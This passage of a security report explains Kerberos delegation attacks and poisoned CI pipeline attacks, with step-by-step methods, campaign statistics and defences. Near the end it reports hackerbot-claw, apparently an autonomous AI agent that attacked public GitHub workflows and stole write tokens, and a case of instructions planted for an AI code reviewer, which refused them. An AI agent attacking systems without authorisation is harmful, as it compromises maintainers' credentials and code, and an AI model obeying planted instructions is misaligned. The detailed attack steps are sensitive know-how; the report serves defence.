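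The list limits which machines the attacker can reach more effectively than it limits which services. The service name in a ticket isn't encrypted, and many Windows services on one machine share the machine's account and key. Shamir describes how an attacker with a ticket for a machine's time service can relabel the ticket for the same machine's file service.

By default, only domain administrators can change these settings. Shamir quotes the specification's warning that the two additions together give a service "a degree of power similar to that of the KDC itself". The KDC is the part of a domain controller that issues tickets.

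### Letting the target decide

Constrained delegation worked only within one domain, and the people who ran a database had no way to know which web servers could delegate to it. Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview* gives these limitations as reasons for *resource-based constrained delegation*, introduced in Windows Server 2012. With this newer form, the database server's own directory object lists the accounts that may access it on behalf of users. This *incoming list* is stored in the attribute msDS-AllowedToActOnBehalfOfOtherIdentity.

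When the web server makes an S4U2Proxy request, the domain controller needs to find only one of two entries. It first looks for the database on the web server's outgoing list. According to Compass Security's *Kerberos Deep Dive P6 RBCD* (2025), if the database isn't there, the domain controller looks for the web server on the database's incoming list.

The incoming list works as a launch check, but it is only as reliable as the control over who edits it. Editing it requires write access to the attribute on that one object. Administrators often give this access to people who aren't domain administrators, and a computer can also edit its own list.

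The resource-based form has no equivalent of the "Kerberos only" setting, because that setting belongs to the account that delegates, not the target. Microsoft says the domain controller always allows protocol transition in this form. However, the ticket records whether the user proved their identity to the domain controller or a service merely asserted it, and the target's owner can write access rules that distinguish the two.

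### Shamir's finding

In October 2018 Elad Shamir and Will Schroeder worked out that someone who could edit a computer's incoming list could take over that computer. They believed the attacker also needed an account with permission for protocol transition, which is hard to obtain.

While testing a change to an attack tool, Shamir removed that permission from the account and expected an error. S4U2Self returned a non-forwardable ticket, and S4U2Proxy accepted it anyway. Shamir reported this to Microsoft as a bug, then found that the specification required this behavior. In the resource-based form, the domain controller refused such a ticket only if the user's account was marked as not delegable.

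The attacker therefore needed only write access to the target's incoming list and control of any account with an SPN. The second was easy to get, because Active Directory by default lets each ordinary user create up to 10 computer accounts. The user chooses the new account's password and can give it an SPN, and no actual computer has to exist. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker creates a computer account.
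2. The attacker adds this account to the target's incoming list.
3. Logged in as the new account, the attacker uses S4U2Self to get a ticket to that account in the name of someone who administers the target.
4. The attacker sends this ticket in an S4U2Proxy request. The domain controller finds the new account on the incoming list and returns a ticket to the target in the administrator's name.
5. The attacker presents the ticket, and the target grants administrator access.

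The administrator doesn't have to log in, click on anything or reveal a password. SpecterOps' *A Case Study in Wagging the Dog* repeats the attack in a test domain, using an account that could write to a domain controller's object but had no other special rights. The resulting ticket gave access to the domain controller's files. A ticket for a different service on the same machine would have let the attacker copy the domain's password data.

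Shamir also found a way around "Kerberos only". An attacker who controls a web server with that setting can add a second account to the web server's incoming list. The second account then uses S4U2Proxy to obtain a ticket to the web server in the name of any delegable user. Tickets from S4U2Proxy are always forwardable, so the web server can use this one to reach the services on its outgoing list.

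In December 2018 Microsoft told Shamir that it would not release a security update and would improve its documentation.

### Why a later update didn't stop the attack

Microsoft later changed the rule about forwardable tickets to fix a vulnerability affecting organisations that used resource-based delegation together with Protected Users, a group for sensitive accounts. An update in December 2020 let domain controllers refuse non-forwardable tickets for resource-based delegation too, and Microsoft made this the default on 9 March 2021.

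This would have stopped the attack as Shamir first described it, but Microsoft had also changed which tickets are forwardable. In a July 2021 exchange with the Microsoft engineer McCashland, the developer Isaac Boukris reported that any service with an empty outgoing list now received forwardable tickets from S4U2Self (McCashland, 2021, *Clarify the new NonForwardableDelegation flag*).

In *Query regarding S4U2Self protocol extension*, Mehta (2021) tested both situations on a fully updated server, using an account without permission for protocol transition. When the account had something on its outgoing list, its ticket wasn't forwardable and S4U2Proxy failed. When the list was empty, the ticket was forwardable and S4U2Proxy succeeded. A newly created computer account has an empty list, so the five steps still work.

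Mehta couldn't get around the first result by changing the ticket's forwardable flag, because another update had made domain controllers sign these tickets and check the signature.

By 2026 the attack was standard in security testing. *Exploring cross-domain & cross-forest RBCD* (Msika, 2026) describes how to carry it out between domains, including domains in different *forests* (groups of domains that trust each other). In July a follow-up from the same company, Synacktiv, reported that an attacker can impersonate any user in a forest of three or more domains where delegation rights allow it.

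### Who can edit the incoming list

Mollema's *Abusing forgotten permissions on computer objects in Active Directory* shows how administrators grant write access to the list by accident. When an administrator creates a computer's account in advance, they choose which user or group may join the computer to the domain. That user or group receives several permissions on the account and keeps them after the computer has joined.

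One of these permissions covers User-Account-Restrictions, a *property set*, which is a group of attributes that administrators can make writable with a single entry. The incoming list is in this set. If the administrator chose "Everyone" so that any technician could set up the machine, every user in the domain can edit the list and take over the computer. Someone who creates a computer object directly through the directory's programming interface also gets this permission.

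BloodHound, a tool that maps attack paths in Active Directory, didn't include the permission until Mollema added it. Mollema suspected that the problem was common but had no solid data. SpecterOps' *WriteAccountRestrictions (WAR)* (2025) provides some evidence. Attack paths that use write access to the property set, which BloodHound calls WriteAccountRestrictions, were among the ten most common types across SpecterOps' customers. SpecterOps sells attack-path software, so its customers aren't a random sample, but they presumably pay more attention to such permissions than most organisations do.

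SpecterOps studied failover clusters, groups of Windows servers in which one server takes over when another fails. Each cluster has virtual computer accounts in the directory. The most common way to compromise a cluster was to use the WriteAccountRestrictions permission that a built-in group, such as Everyone or Domain Computers, had on those accounts.

At one customer, an account used for joining computers to the domain had this permission on every computer in the domain, including some whose accounts were created several years before it. Nobody could have chosen the joining account when those computers were set up, so Mollema's explanation didn't fit. SpecterOps traced the permission to the top of the domain, from which every computer inherited it. An administrator had put it there deliberately, as many guides to domain joining advise. Microsoft's guidance, updated in September 2025, still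 recommended giving accounts that join computers write access to the property set.

The property set also includes an attribute that holds account settings. Someone with write access can use it to re-enable a disabled account, but turning on unconstrained delegation requires a separate right. In a test domain, SpecterOps combined this access with permission to reset passwords. It re-enabled the account of a retired server that already had unconstrained delegation, then captured a domain controller's TGT.

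Attackers can also use a computer's right to edit its own list. They trick the computer into logging in to a machine they control, relay that login to a domain controller and change the list in the computer's name. *The worst of both worlds*, also by Mollema, describes a version in which an attacker who started without credentials could take over any Windows computer in the domain from the same part of the network.

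### Delegated managed service accounts

In Windows Server 2025, Microsoft introduced the *delegated managed service account* (dMSA) to replace older service accounts. When an administrator migrates an old account to a dMSA, the dMSA takes over the old account's permissions so that software keeps working. Gordon (2025), in *BadSuccessor*, research for the security company Akamai, found that an attacker could fake such a migration:

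1. The attacker finds an organisational unit (a folder of directory objects) in which they may create objects, and creates a dMSA there. As its creator, the attacker can change all its attributes.
2. The attacker sets one attribute to name a domain administrator as the account being replaced, and another to mark the migration as complete.
3. The attacker logs in as the dMSA. The domain controller issues a TGT that includes the administrator's identity and groups.

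The attacker needed no permission on the administrator's account. The domain controller also supplied an encryption key for that account, which the attacker could use to log in directly as the administrator. The faked migration gave the attacker the administrator's permissions throughout the domain, whereas in Shamir's attack the borrowed identity works only on the computer whose list the attacker edited.

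An organisation could be vulnerable without using dMSAs. SpecterOps' *Understanding & Mitigating BadSuccessor* (2025) lists the conditions as one domain controller running Windows Server 2025 and a KDS root key, from which Active Directory derives the passwords of managed accounts. In 91% of the environments that Akamai examined, users outside the domain administrators' group had the necessary permissions. The figure covers only permissions, not whether those environments already had a Windows Server 2025 domain controller.

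Microsoft rated the problem as moderate because an attacker needed existing permissions in the directory. Gordon disagreed, pointing out that organisations commonly let people create objects in an organisational unit and that security tools didn't treat this permission as critical. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft August 2025 Patch Tuesday* (2025) reported no known attacks at that point.

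Gordon (2025) tested the fix in *BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)*. The attacker can still name any account as the one being replaced, but the domain controller issues a ticket only if that account's object also references the dMSA. The attacker therefore needs write access to the administrator's object. Anyone with that access already has other ways to take over the account, though Gordon notes that the dMSA method may be more reliable and leaves different traces in the logs.

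Another flaw disclosed in 2025 was in constrained delegation itself. An attacker able to intercept network traffic could impersonate arbitrary users and eventually control the domain, according to the summary of the Black Hat Europe talk *You Win Some, You CheckSum* (2025).

### Requests instead of code

A Lambda function or a Kubernetes pod runs the attacker's code under a stronger identity. In Active Directory, the attacker runs tools on their own machine, and only the requests carry the stronger identity. Here the work is a request, and the executor is the server that carries it out.

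| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained delegation used as intended | The web server, which turns the clerk's request into a query | The clerk, by logging in | The clerk | The clerk, through the web page |
| Web server taken over, with protocol transition | The attacker | The attacker, from all delegable users | The attacker | The attacker |
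| Shamir's attack | The attacker | The attacker, from all delegable users | The attacker | The attacker |
| Faked dMSA migration before the fix | The attacker | The attacker, from all accounts in the domain | The attacker | The attacker |

In Shamir's attack, the attacker can use an administrator's identity against only one target, so E(x) would be too high if it included everything the administrator can do. But an administrator of a computer can run programs on it and take credentials from its memory, so if a domain administrator is logged in there, the attacker may be able to reach the rest of the domain.

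### Testing the defences

An administrator can mark a user as "sensitive and cannot be delegated" or add them to the Protected Users group. S4U2Self tickets for these users aren't forwardable, so the attack fails at the fourth step. This works only if it covers everyone who administers the target, because the attacker can impersonate any administrator who isn't protected.

Computer accounts need protection too, since some have administrator rights on other machines. Silverfort's *Delegation Part Two* criticises the common assumption that delegation puts only human users at risk. Shamir had never seen an organisation mark its computer accounts as sensitive. *Wagging the dog* (2019), a summary published by Shamir's employer, recommends doing so, but the full article doesn't, because Shamir hadn't tested the effects thoroughly.

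Neither protection covers a computer whose own credentials the attacker has stolen. Shamir found that the attacker can still use S4U2Self to get a ticket for that computer in a protected administrator's name. The ticket isn't forwardable, but the attacker doesn't need to forward it. The attacker can correct the ticket's service name, which isn't encrypted, and then use the ticket to log in to the computer as the administrator.

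Someone with WriteAccountRestrictions on a user's object can remove the user's "sensitive" mark. Membership of Protected Users is stored on the group's object, so this permission doesn't let them change it. Before Microsoft's fix, a faked dMSA migration worked against users with either protection.

Setting the machine account quota to zero stops ordinary users from creating computer accounts. The attacker then needs another account with an SPN, such as that of any workstation they have taken over. Synacktiv also examined a variant in which the attacker uses an ordinary user account without an SPN and replaces its stored password hash with a key from the ticket exchange. With a zero quota, designated accounts have to join computers to the domain, and SpecterOps found administrators giving these accounts too much access.

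Restricting who can edit incoming lists addresses the cause. SpecterOps recommends finding permissions granted at the top of the domain and moving them to the lowest level that still works. New computers can start in a separate organisational unit, so that the account that joins them to the domain doesn't gain access to existing computers. Disabled accounts can go in another unit that doesn't inherit permissions.

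Shamir suggests that organisations forbid everyone from writing to the attribute if they don't use resource-based delegation. In Windows, permissions set directly on an object override inherited ones, so a ban at the top of the domain doesn't cancel the forgotten permissions that Mollema found. Administrators have to remove those from each computer. Banning computers from editing their own lists blocks the relay attack. Requiring signed connections to the directory with channel binding, which ties each login to its connection, also blocks it.

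Active Directory doesn't log changes to incoming lists by default. Mollema recommends turning this logging on and expects few false alarms, having yet to hear of anyone using the feature legitimately. After an attack, the target's log shows the administrator's name. To find the account the attacker used, an investigator has to check the domain controller's record of the ticket request, which also lists the service that asked to act for the user.

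## CI pipelines: changing what the build runs

Developers keep a software project's files in a *repository*, often on a hosting site such as GitHub. A CI pipeline builds and tests the software when someone changes those files, and many pipelines also publish the result. Publishing requires credentials, which the pipeline holds so individual developers don't have to. But the pipeline runs commands written in files in the same repository, so anyone who can change those files can often use the credentials.

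### From a push to a running job

A repository can have many *branches*, parallel versions of the files that let developers work without disturbing each other. The accepted version is on the default branch, usually called main. A developer records a change in a branch as a *commit*, then *pushes* (uploads) it to the hosting site. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one branch into another, so that other developers can review the change first.

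GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions. It handles a push like this:

1. The push creates an *event*. GitHub looks in the new commit for workflow files that respond to it. Each workflow file lists one or more *jobs*, with the commands for each.
2. GitHub assigns each job to a *runner*, the machine that will carry it out. This may be a temporary virtual machine from GitHub or a machine the organisation runs itself.
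3. GitHub gives the job a *job token*, a temporary credential for the repository. The job also receives any stored secrets that the workflow file requests.
4. The runner fetches the repository's files, runs the commands and records their output in a log.

The runner is the executor, but it has no single execution identity because a job can act under every credential it receives. For example, the job token might let the job change the repository, while a secret might let it sign in to a cloud account.

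GitHub won't display a stored secret's value to anyone, not even an administrator. But by default it makes no check on repository secrets when a workflow launches, so any workflow file in the repository can request any of them, along with organisation-wide secrets shared with that repository. According to GitHub (2026), everyone with write access can trigger workflows by default.

### Editing the workflow file

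*Poisoned pipeline execution* means getting a CI pipeline to run an attacker's commands by changing files or text the pipeline acts on. In the *direct* form, the attacker changes the workflow file.

Suppose a delivery company keeps the code for its parcel-tracking website in a repository called parcels, and 12 developers can write to it. The repository has two secrets: a registry token that can publish packages the company's other software installs, and a production key that can change the live website.

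The workflow file has two jobs, which both use a tool called make. The build job runs on a push to any branch. It builds the software, uploads a test version with the registry token and runs the tests. The deploy job runs only on main and updates the website with the production key.

An attacker has stolen an access token from one of the 12 developers:

1. The attacker creates a new branch and rewrites the workflow file there. The new version requests both secrets and sends them to the attacker's server.
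2. The attacker pushes the branch, which triggers the workflow.
3. GitHub reads the workflow file from the new branch and gives the job both secrets.
4. The runner carries out the commands, and the attacker receives the secrets.

Nobody had to review or merge anything. The rule that restricted the production key to the main branch was in the file the attacker rewrote, so it had no effect. Each of the 12 developers could do the same, so they all have the authority of both credentials, although none of them is allowed to read either one.

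On some CI systems, the attacker can also choose to run the job on a machine with more privileges. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023) gives an example from Jenkins. The attacker edits the pipeline file so that the job runs on a cloud machine with its own AWS role, then uses that role to read stored passwords. Attackers can often easily find the names of such machines and of secrets in the pipeline files of other repositories.

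### Editing a file that the workflow runs

GitHub can prevent a token from changing workflow files while still letting it change everything else. If the attacker's token has this restriction, the attacker can use the *indirect* form, which leaves the workflow file alone and changes something it runs. In parcels, make takes its commands from a file in the repository called a makefile:

1. The attacker creates a new branch and adds a command to the makefile. The command sends the job's environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts, to the attacker's server.
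2. The attacker pushes the branch, which triggers the unchanged workflow.
3. The build job receives the registry token as usual and runs make.
4. Make runs the added command, and the attacker receives the registry token.

The attacker doesn't get the production key this way, because the workflow file requests it only for the deploy job. But if someone merges the changed makefile into main, the deploy job will also run the attacker's command.

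An attacker who edits the workflow file can choose among the available credentials, like someone who creates an AWS Lambda function and picks its role. Editing the makefile is more like replacing the code of an existing function, because the attacker is limited to the credentials the job already receives.

| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
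|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | Anyone who can change the workflow file on some branch | The same person, from the secrets available to the repository | The same person, by pushing | Anyone the commands send data to, or anyone who can read the log |
| Indirect poisoning | Anyone who can change a file that the workflow runs | Whoever wrote the workflow file | The same person who changed the file, by pushing | The same people |

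The company could also protect the makefile, but the attacker could then change a test or a script. Palo Alto Networks adds to this list the configuration files of code checkers and security scanners, many of which can load outside code. Any of these files may refer to others that need protection too. Tests run the application, so an attacker could also put the command in the application's code. A complete list of files to protect would include most of the repository.

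A command that looks harmless can still let unreviewed code use a pipeline's credentials. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud resources, has a *plan* command that only previews changes, and pipelines often run it on code that nobody has reviewed. That code can name a plugin for Terraform to load, and the plugin can run any command. Many pipelines give *plan* the same credentials as the command that makes the changes, although previewing needs only read access.

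### Names and definitions

The security company Cider Security introduced the term "poisoned pipeline execution" in 2022. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes it as CICD-SEC-4 in its top ten risks for CI systems. In May 2025, the research organisation MITRE added it to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack methods, as technique T1677. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025) describes the direct and indirect forms, and a public form in which a stranger without write access submits a pull request.

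Gazzillo's *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* (2026) defines a broader category, the *pipeline code attack*, as a malicious change to pipeline code that causes "malicious flows" when the pipeline runs. A flow is malicious if it gives the attacker indirect access to something sensitive, for example by sending a credential to an outside server. The definition assumes that the attacker can change the pipeline's code but cannot directly access the machine that runs it.

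Gazzillo's category covers attacks in which nobody touches the victim's repository. For example, Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program's code is tested, and many pipelines automatically downloaded and ran a script from its site. Attackers changed that script and collected thousands of credentials. The category also includes the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library whose developers used no CI service. The malicious build code ran on the machines of people who built the library from source. The category excludes changes to the application's own code, even though a pipeline may run that code in its tests.

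Gazzillo argues that defenders should restrict what a running pipeline can read and where it can send data, since this could stop an attack no matter how the attacker got in. In research that Gazzillo cites, restricting the build phase's permissions stopped the XZ Utils attack.

### The wfx-loot campaign

On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using stolen GitHub credentials to plant a secret-stealing script in other people's pipelines. The attacker's own labels included "wfx" for the script and "loot" for what it stole, so the security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot. The attack on each repository had up to four steps:

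1. The attacker opened a pull request that appeared to contain notes on a dependency audit. This tested whether the stolen account could write to the repository.
2. If the repository looked suitable, the attacker pushed a script of about 1,500 lines.
3. The pipeline ran the script, which collected secrets, the contents of the runner's memory and cloud credentials, and sent them to the attacker.
4. The attacker reverted the change and deleted the run and its logs, usually within about a minute.

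The attacker used both forms of poisoning to run the script. They usually added it to an existing workflow file but sometimes put it in a new one on a temporary branch. In other repositories, they attached it to the installation step of npm, the JavaScript package manager, so it could also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes another hiding place, shell scripts that the pipeline already ran.

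Bailey (2026) reports in *wfx-loot* that Aikido counted 4,837 stolen accounts and 61,764 probed repositories, and that the script ran in at least 1,835 of them (about 3%). Of the test pull requests, 10,431 were in repositories that the stolen account didn't own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member.

Another company, SafeDep, counted 8,093 repositories that received malicious commits in the first two days, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). Comparing this with Aikido's figure suggests that the script ran in roughly a quarter of the repositories where the attacker planted it. The comparison is approximate because SafeDep searched only default branches. Both companies could see only public repositories.

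### What decided whether the script ran

StepSecurity found that the attacker pushed the script only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it to run. The attacker didn't exploit a flaw in GitHub. The Hacker News reports that in most of the other repositories, the attacker either pushed nothing after the test or failed because of the repository's settings or the account's permissions.

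For the attack to work, the token needed write access to a branch and permission to change workflow files if the attacker wanted to edit one. The repository had to have GitHub Actions turned on, and it needed a workflow that responded to the push unless the attacker could add one.

In 7,309 of SafeDep's 8,093 repositories (90%), the attacker edited an existing workflow, so most of the tokens used on these repositories could evidently change workflow files. In another 771, the attacker used a script that npm runs during installation, which doesn't require permission to change workflow files. That may be why the attacker used it, but the script runs in the pipeline only if a workflow installs the project's packages.

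The attacker had several kinds of token. StepSecurity traced 173 of the test pull requests, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to the hosting company Fly.io's app. Users had let the app act for them by connecting their GitHub accounts to it. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and doesn't know how the attacker got the tokens.

### After the secrets were stolen

The script used the stolen credentials to enter cloud accounts and make sure the attacker could return. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the script created long-lived AWS keys and rewrote a role's trust policy so that any AWS account could assume the role. The script also added credentials in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in. Replacing every stolen secret doesn't undo the changes to the trust policy or Azure, so the owner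 has to find and reverse them separately.

An owner who looked at the repository afterwards might see nothing wrong, because often the only trace was a gap in the workflow's sequential run numbers on GitHub, just after the attacker's commit. The test pull requests were easier to spot, but about 90% were still open on 12 November, which suggests most owners hadn't noticed them.

Blocking the attacker's servers stopped working within two days, because from about 05:30 UTC on 12 November new copies of the script sent the data to a Telegram chat. Some projects' automated release processes also published the script by accident, in one PHP package and two versions of a Go module. In the Go module, the script was only in a workflow file, which Go doesn't run when it builds the module.

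Many of the victims had already been hit by GhostAction, a campaign that struck GitHub in October. The wfx-loot campaign hit the accounts of GhostAction victims at a much higher rate than other accounts. In over 100 repositories, the attacker added the script to workflow files that GhostAction had planted. Aikido thinks different attackers were probably behind the two campaigns.

### Why masking secrets in logs doesn't protect them

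GitHub hides secrets in workflow logs by replacing each value with asterisks. This helps when a developer prints a secret by mistake, but an attacker who controls the job's commands can easily bypass it.

*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign to steal repository secrets by adding CI workflows. McCarthy and Ramati, researchers at the security company Wiz, had been tracking the campaign since 15 September 2026. They recovered more than 13,500 branches that the attacker had planted from over 850 compromised accounts. Each branch had a new workflow file designed to print the repository's secrets into the log. Where GitHub ran the workflow, the attacker's tool downloaded the log through GitHub's API and then deleted the run.

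GitHub masks a secret only where its exact value appears. The workflow converted the values to a different encoding before printing them, so GitHub's filter didn't match them and the log showed the encoded values in full. GitHub could add this encoding to its filter, but an attacker could switch to another one or reverse the characters. An attacker who sends the secrets directly to a server, as in wfx-loot, doesn't need the log.

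Gheist is also a difficult case for Gazzillo's proposal to restrict where pipelines can send data. The secrets left through GitHub's own service, so defenders had no connection to an unfamiliar server to block. A restriction would have had to stop the job from reading the secrets.

### Protecting the repository

The following table shows which secrets the attacker could steal from parcels by working on a new branch, if the company used each protection on its own.

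| Protection | By editing the workflow file | By editing the makefile |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both secrets | The registry token |
| Required review for changes to main | Both secrets | The registry token |
| Code owners for workflow files | Both secrets | The registry token |
| Tokens that can't change workflow files | Neither | The registry token |
| Read-only job token | Both secrets | The registry token |
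| Both secrets limited to main, with required review | Neither | Neither |

**Branch protection** lets the company set rules for changing a branch, such as requiring another developer to approve every change to main. That rule would have blocked wfx-loot's usual method of pushing straight to the default branch, but a workflow on an unprotected branch can still request the repository's secrets.

Attackers can also get around the rules that protect main. Some of the accounts stolen in wfx-loot belonged to bots with permission to bypass branch protection. The wfx script forged passing results for the automated checks that a rule may require. The IT consultancy ConSol warns that if a setting lets workflows approve pull requests, a workflow could approve and merge a change that no person has seen. ConSol also recommends cancelling earlier approvals when someone pushes new commits, so that an attacker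 can't add a command after the review.

**Code owners are** the people listed in a repository file as responsible for particular files or folders. A branch protection rule can require one of them to approve changes to those files on GitHub. The company could make two senior developers the owners of all workflow files, so that an ordinary colleague couldn't approve a workflow change. But the requirement applies when someone merges into the protected branch, and by then a workflow on the attacker's branch may already have run. The requirement also doesn't cover the makefile unless the company assigns owners to it too.

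On GitHub, tokens and apps need **a separate permission to change workflow files**, in addition to ordinary write access. Removing this permission from tokens that don't need it prevents direct poisoning with those tokens, even on a new branch, but doesn't prevent indirect poisoning. The requirement also doesn't apply to developers who push with an SSH key, which is often stored on their own computer. Someone who steals a developer's key can change workflow files wherever that developer has write access.

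**A read-only job token** lets a job fetch the repository's files but not change them. GitHub made this the default for new organisations in February 2023. But a workflow file can give the token more permissions, so the default doesn't limit someone who can edit that file. It limits an attacker who can change only the makefile, but that attacker could already write to the repository with the stolen token. It helps more when the malicious command comes from somewhere else, such as a compromised package. The setting has no effect on secrets. Gheist's workflow removed all permissions from its job token and still received every secret it requested.

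**Limiting secrets to protected branches** stops both attacks in the table. GitLab, another hosting site, lets an administrator mark a secret as protected so that only pipelines on protected branches or tags receive it. On GitHub, an administrator can attach the secret to an *environment*, such as "production", that accepts jobs only from main. An environment without such a restriction doesn't help much, because Gheist's tool looked up each repository's environments and requested their secrets too.

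The build job in parcels uses the registry token on every branch, so with this protection the company would have to stop uploading test versions from branches other than main or use a weaker token for them. It also has to review changes to main carefully. If a reviewer approves a pull request without noticing a new line in the makefile, the deploy job will run that line with the production key.

Instead of storing a cloud key, a pipeline can prove to the cloud platform which repository and branch it is running for and receive temporary credentials in return. In some of the organisations that Gheist attacked, however, workflows on the attacker's branches assumed AWS roles. IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026) reports Wiz's advice to make cloud roles trust only protected branches.

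### GitHub's newer controls

In June 2026 GitHub released a preview of rules that control who may trigger workflows and which events may trigger them. GitHub says these rules let an organisation separate the people who contribute code from those who run its CI. The company could let all 12 developers push to parcels but only 3 of them trigger workflows. Tokens stolen from the other 9 could not then be used to trigger the pipeline, but those developers' pushes would no longer start the tests automatically.

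Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has also held workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. A collaborator with write access has to approve such a run in a logged-in web session, so an attacker who has only a token can't approve it (GitHub, 2026). McCarthy and Ramati found that this protection stopped every Gheist run they checked in a public repository. It doesn't cover private repositories or the version of GitHub that organisations host themselves, and Gheist succeeded in both.

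The hold was already in place when wfx-loot ran in at least 1,835 public repositories. Gheist added a new workflow on a new branch, but wfx-loot usually changed an existing workflow on the default branch, which GitHub may find harder to distinguish from a developer's ordinary work.

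## CI pipelines: pull requests from strangers

The attackers behind wfx-loot and Gheist used stolen accounts that could already write to a repository. A stranger without write access can still send a pull request to a public repository, and many projects test it automatically. Using such a pull request to run malicious code is the public form of poisoned pipeline execution. GitHub normally runs a stranger's code without access to the project's secrets, but a project's workflow can remove that protection.

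### Forks and the two triggers

Anyone with a GitHub account can make their own copy of a public repository, called a *fork*, and change it freely. To offer the changes to the original, or *base*, repository, they open a pull request from the fork.

When a stranger opens a pull request, GitHub can start a workflow through either the `pull_request` or the `pull_request_target` event. With `pull_request`, GitHub takes both the workflow file and the code from the pull request, so the stranger controls everything the job runs. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that such a job gets a read-only job token and no other secrets.

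Those limits also stopped workflows from labeling or commenting on a stranger's pull request, because both require write access. In August 2020 GitHub added a second trigger, pull_request_target, for these tasks. According to GitHub (2020), it runs the base repository's workflow and code, so the workflow gets secrets and a token with write access. The stranger can therefore decide when to start a privileged workflow whose commands the project's maintainers wrote.

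GitHub originally took the workflow from the branch that a pull request targeted, so a stranger could target an old branch whose workflow still had a flaw the maintainers had fixed on main. Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow from the default branch, as it announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

### Running the fork's code

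Suppose the delivery company makes its parcels repository public and has the build job run on pull_request. The job fails on pull requests from forks, because it needs the registry token to upload a test version. A developer switches the trigger to pull_request_target. The job now gets the token, but it builds the code on main instead of the contribution. The developer therefore adds a line that fetches the fork's code, and a stranger can now steal the token:

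1. The attacker forks parcels and adds a command to the makefile in the fork.
2. The attacker opens a pull request. GitHub starts the workflow from main and gives the job the registry token.
3. The workflow fetches the attacker's version of the files.
4. The workflow runs make, which runs the added command and sends the token to the attacker.

Nobody at the company has to accept the pull request or even look at it. Fetching the files in step 3 is harmless by itself, and the attack succeeds only because the workflow then runs one of them. It can be hard to be sure that a workflow won't run any of the fetched files because, as with indirect poisoning, many kinds of file can run code.

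Limiting secrets to the `main` branch protected `parcels` against stolen developer tokens, but it doesn't help here. GitHub treats a `pull_request_target` run as coming from the default branch, so an environment that accepts jobs only from `main` will accept this one. If the workflow used the production environment, the attacker would get the production key too.

GitHub's Security Lab described this attack in 2021 as a "pwn request" ("pwn" is slang for "take control of"), according to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026).

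### Text that becomes a command

A workflow can be vulnerable even if it never fetches the fork's code. Some workflows insert a pull request's title or branch name into a shell command, for instance to record where a change came from. GitHub inserts the text before the shell reads the command, so if the text contains shell syntax for another command, the shell runs that too, with the job's credentials. Maintainers can prevent this by passing the text in an environment variable, so the shell treats it as data.

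Comments can cause the same problem. The issue_comment trigger starts a workflow when someone comments on an issue or pull request, and the workflow has access to secrets. Some projects use it so that maintainers can start a task by typing a short command. Unless the workflow checks who wrote the comment, a stranger can start the task too.

An attack of this kind hit the Python package elementary-data in April 2026. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, report that a workflow inserted the text of comments directly into a shell script. The attacker used one comment to run commands under a token that could write to the repository, then added a malicious file and a release tag. The project's own release pipeline published the result.

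| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pull_request from a fork | The stranger | GitHub, which allows only a read-only token | The stranger, by opening the pull request | Anyone who can read the log, or anyone the code sends data to |
| pull_request_target as intended | The maintainers | The maintainers, in the workflow file | The stranger, in the same way | Anyone who can see the label or comment |
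| pull_request_target that runs the fork's code | The stranger, in any file the workflow runs | The maintainers, in the workflow file | The stranger, in the same way | Anyone the code sends data to |
| Workflow that inserts a stranger's text into a command | The maintainers, but the stranger can add commands | The maintainers, in the workflow file | The stranger, with a pull request or comment | Anyone the added command sends data to |

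### hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began searching public repositories for unsafe workflows and attacking them. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used an AI agent called OpenClaw to find and attack targets. The Open Source Security Foundation warned of the attacks on 1 March in Robinson's advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026).

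Varun Sharma of StepSecurity (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, examined the attacks on seven repositories:

| Target | What started the workflow | Where the attacker put the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | A pull request | A script that checks contributions | It ran and stole a token with write access |
| Akri | A comment | A script that updates version numbers | It ran |
| A Microsoft AI project | A comment | The branch name | It probably ran |
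| A Datadog code scanner | A comment | A file name | It probably ran |
| Ambient Code's platform | A pull request, and later a comment | Instructions for an AI code reviewer | The reviewer refused to follow them |
| Trivy | A pull request | A file that installs the Go language | It ran and stole a token with write access |
| RustPython | A pull request | The branch name | The shell began to run it, but an encoding error stopped it |

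Sharma's article gives different totals for the successful attacks, ranging from four to six. The command certainly ran in three repositories and probably in two more, and the attack on RustPython partly succeeded.

The attacker opened six pull requests in 18 hours on awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go. The first four failed, but the attacker stole the token with the last one. Datadog fixed its workflows within nine hours. It limited the comment command to the project's members and owners, moved the inserted text into environment variables and made the job tokens in eight workflow files read-only.

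### How the attacker stole Trivy's token

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of pipelines run it. One of its workflows used pull_request_target and ran code from the pull request's fork. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged the flaw on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack.

The workflow had access to a token for aqua-bot, an account Aqua used for automated work. *20 Days Later*, another BoostSecurity article (Proulx, 2026), reports that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's repositories used the token, and that it probably gave write access to all of those repositories.

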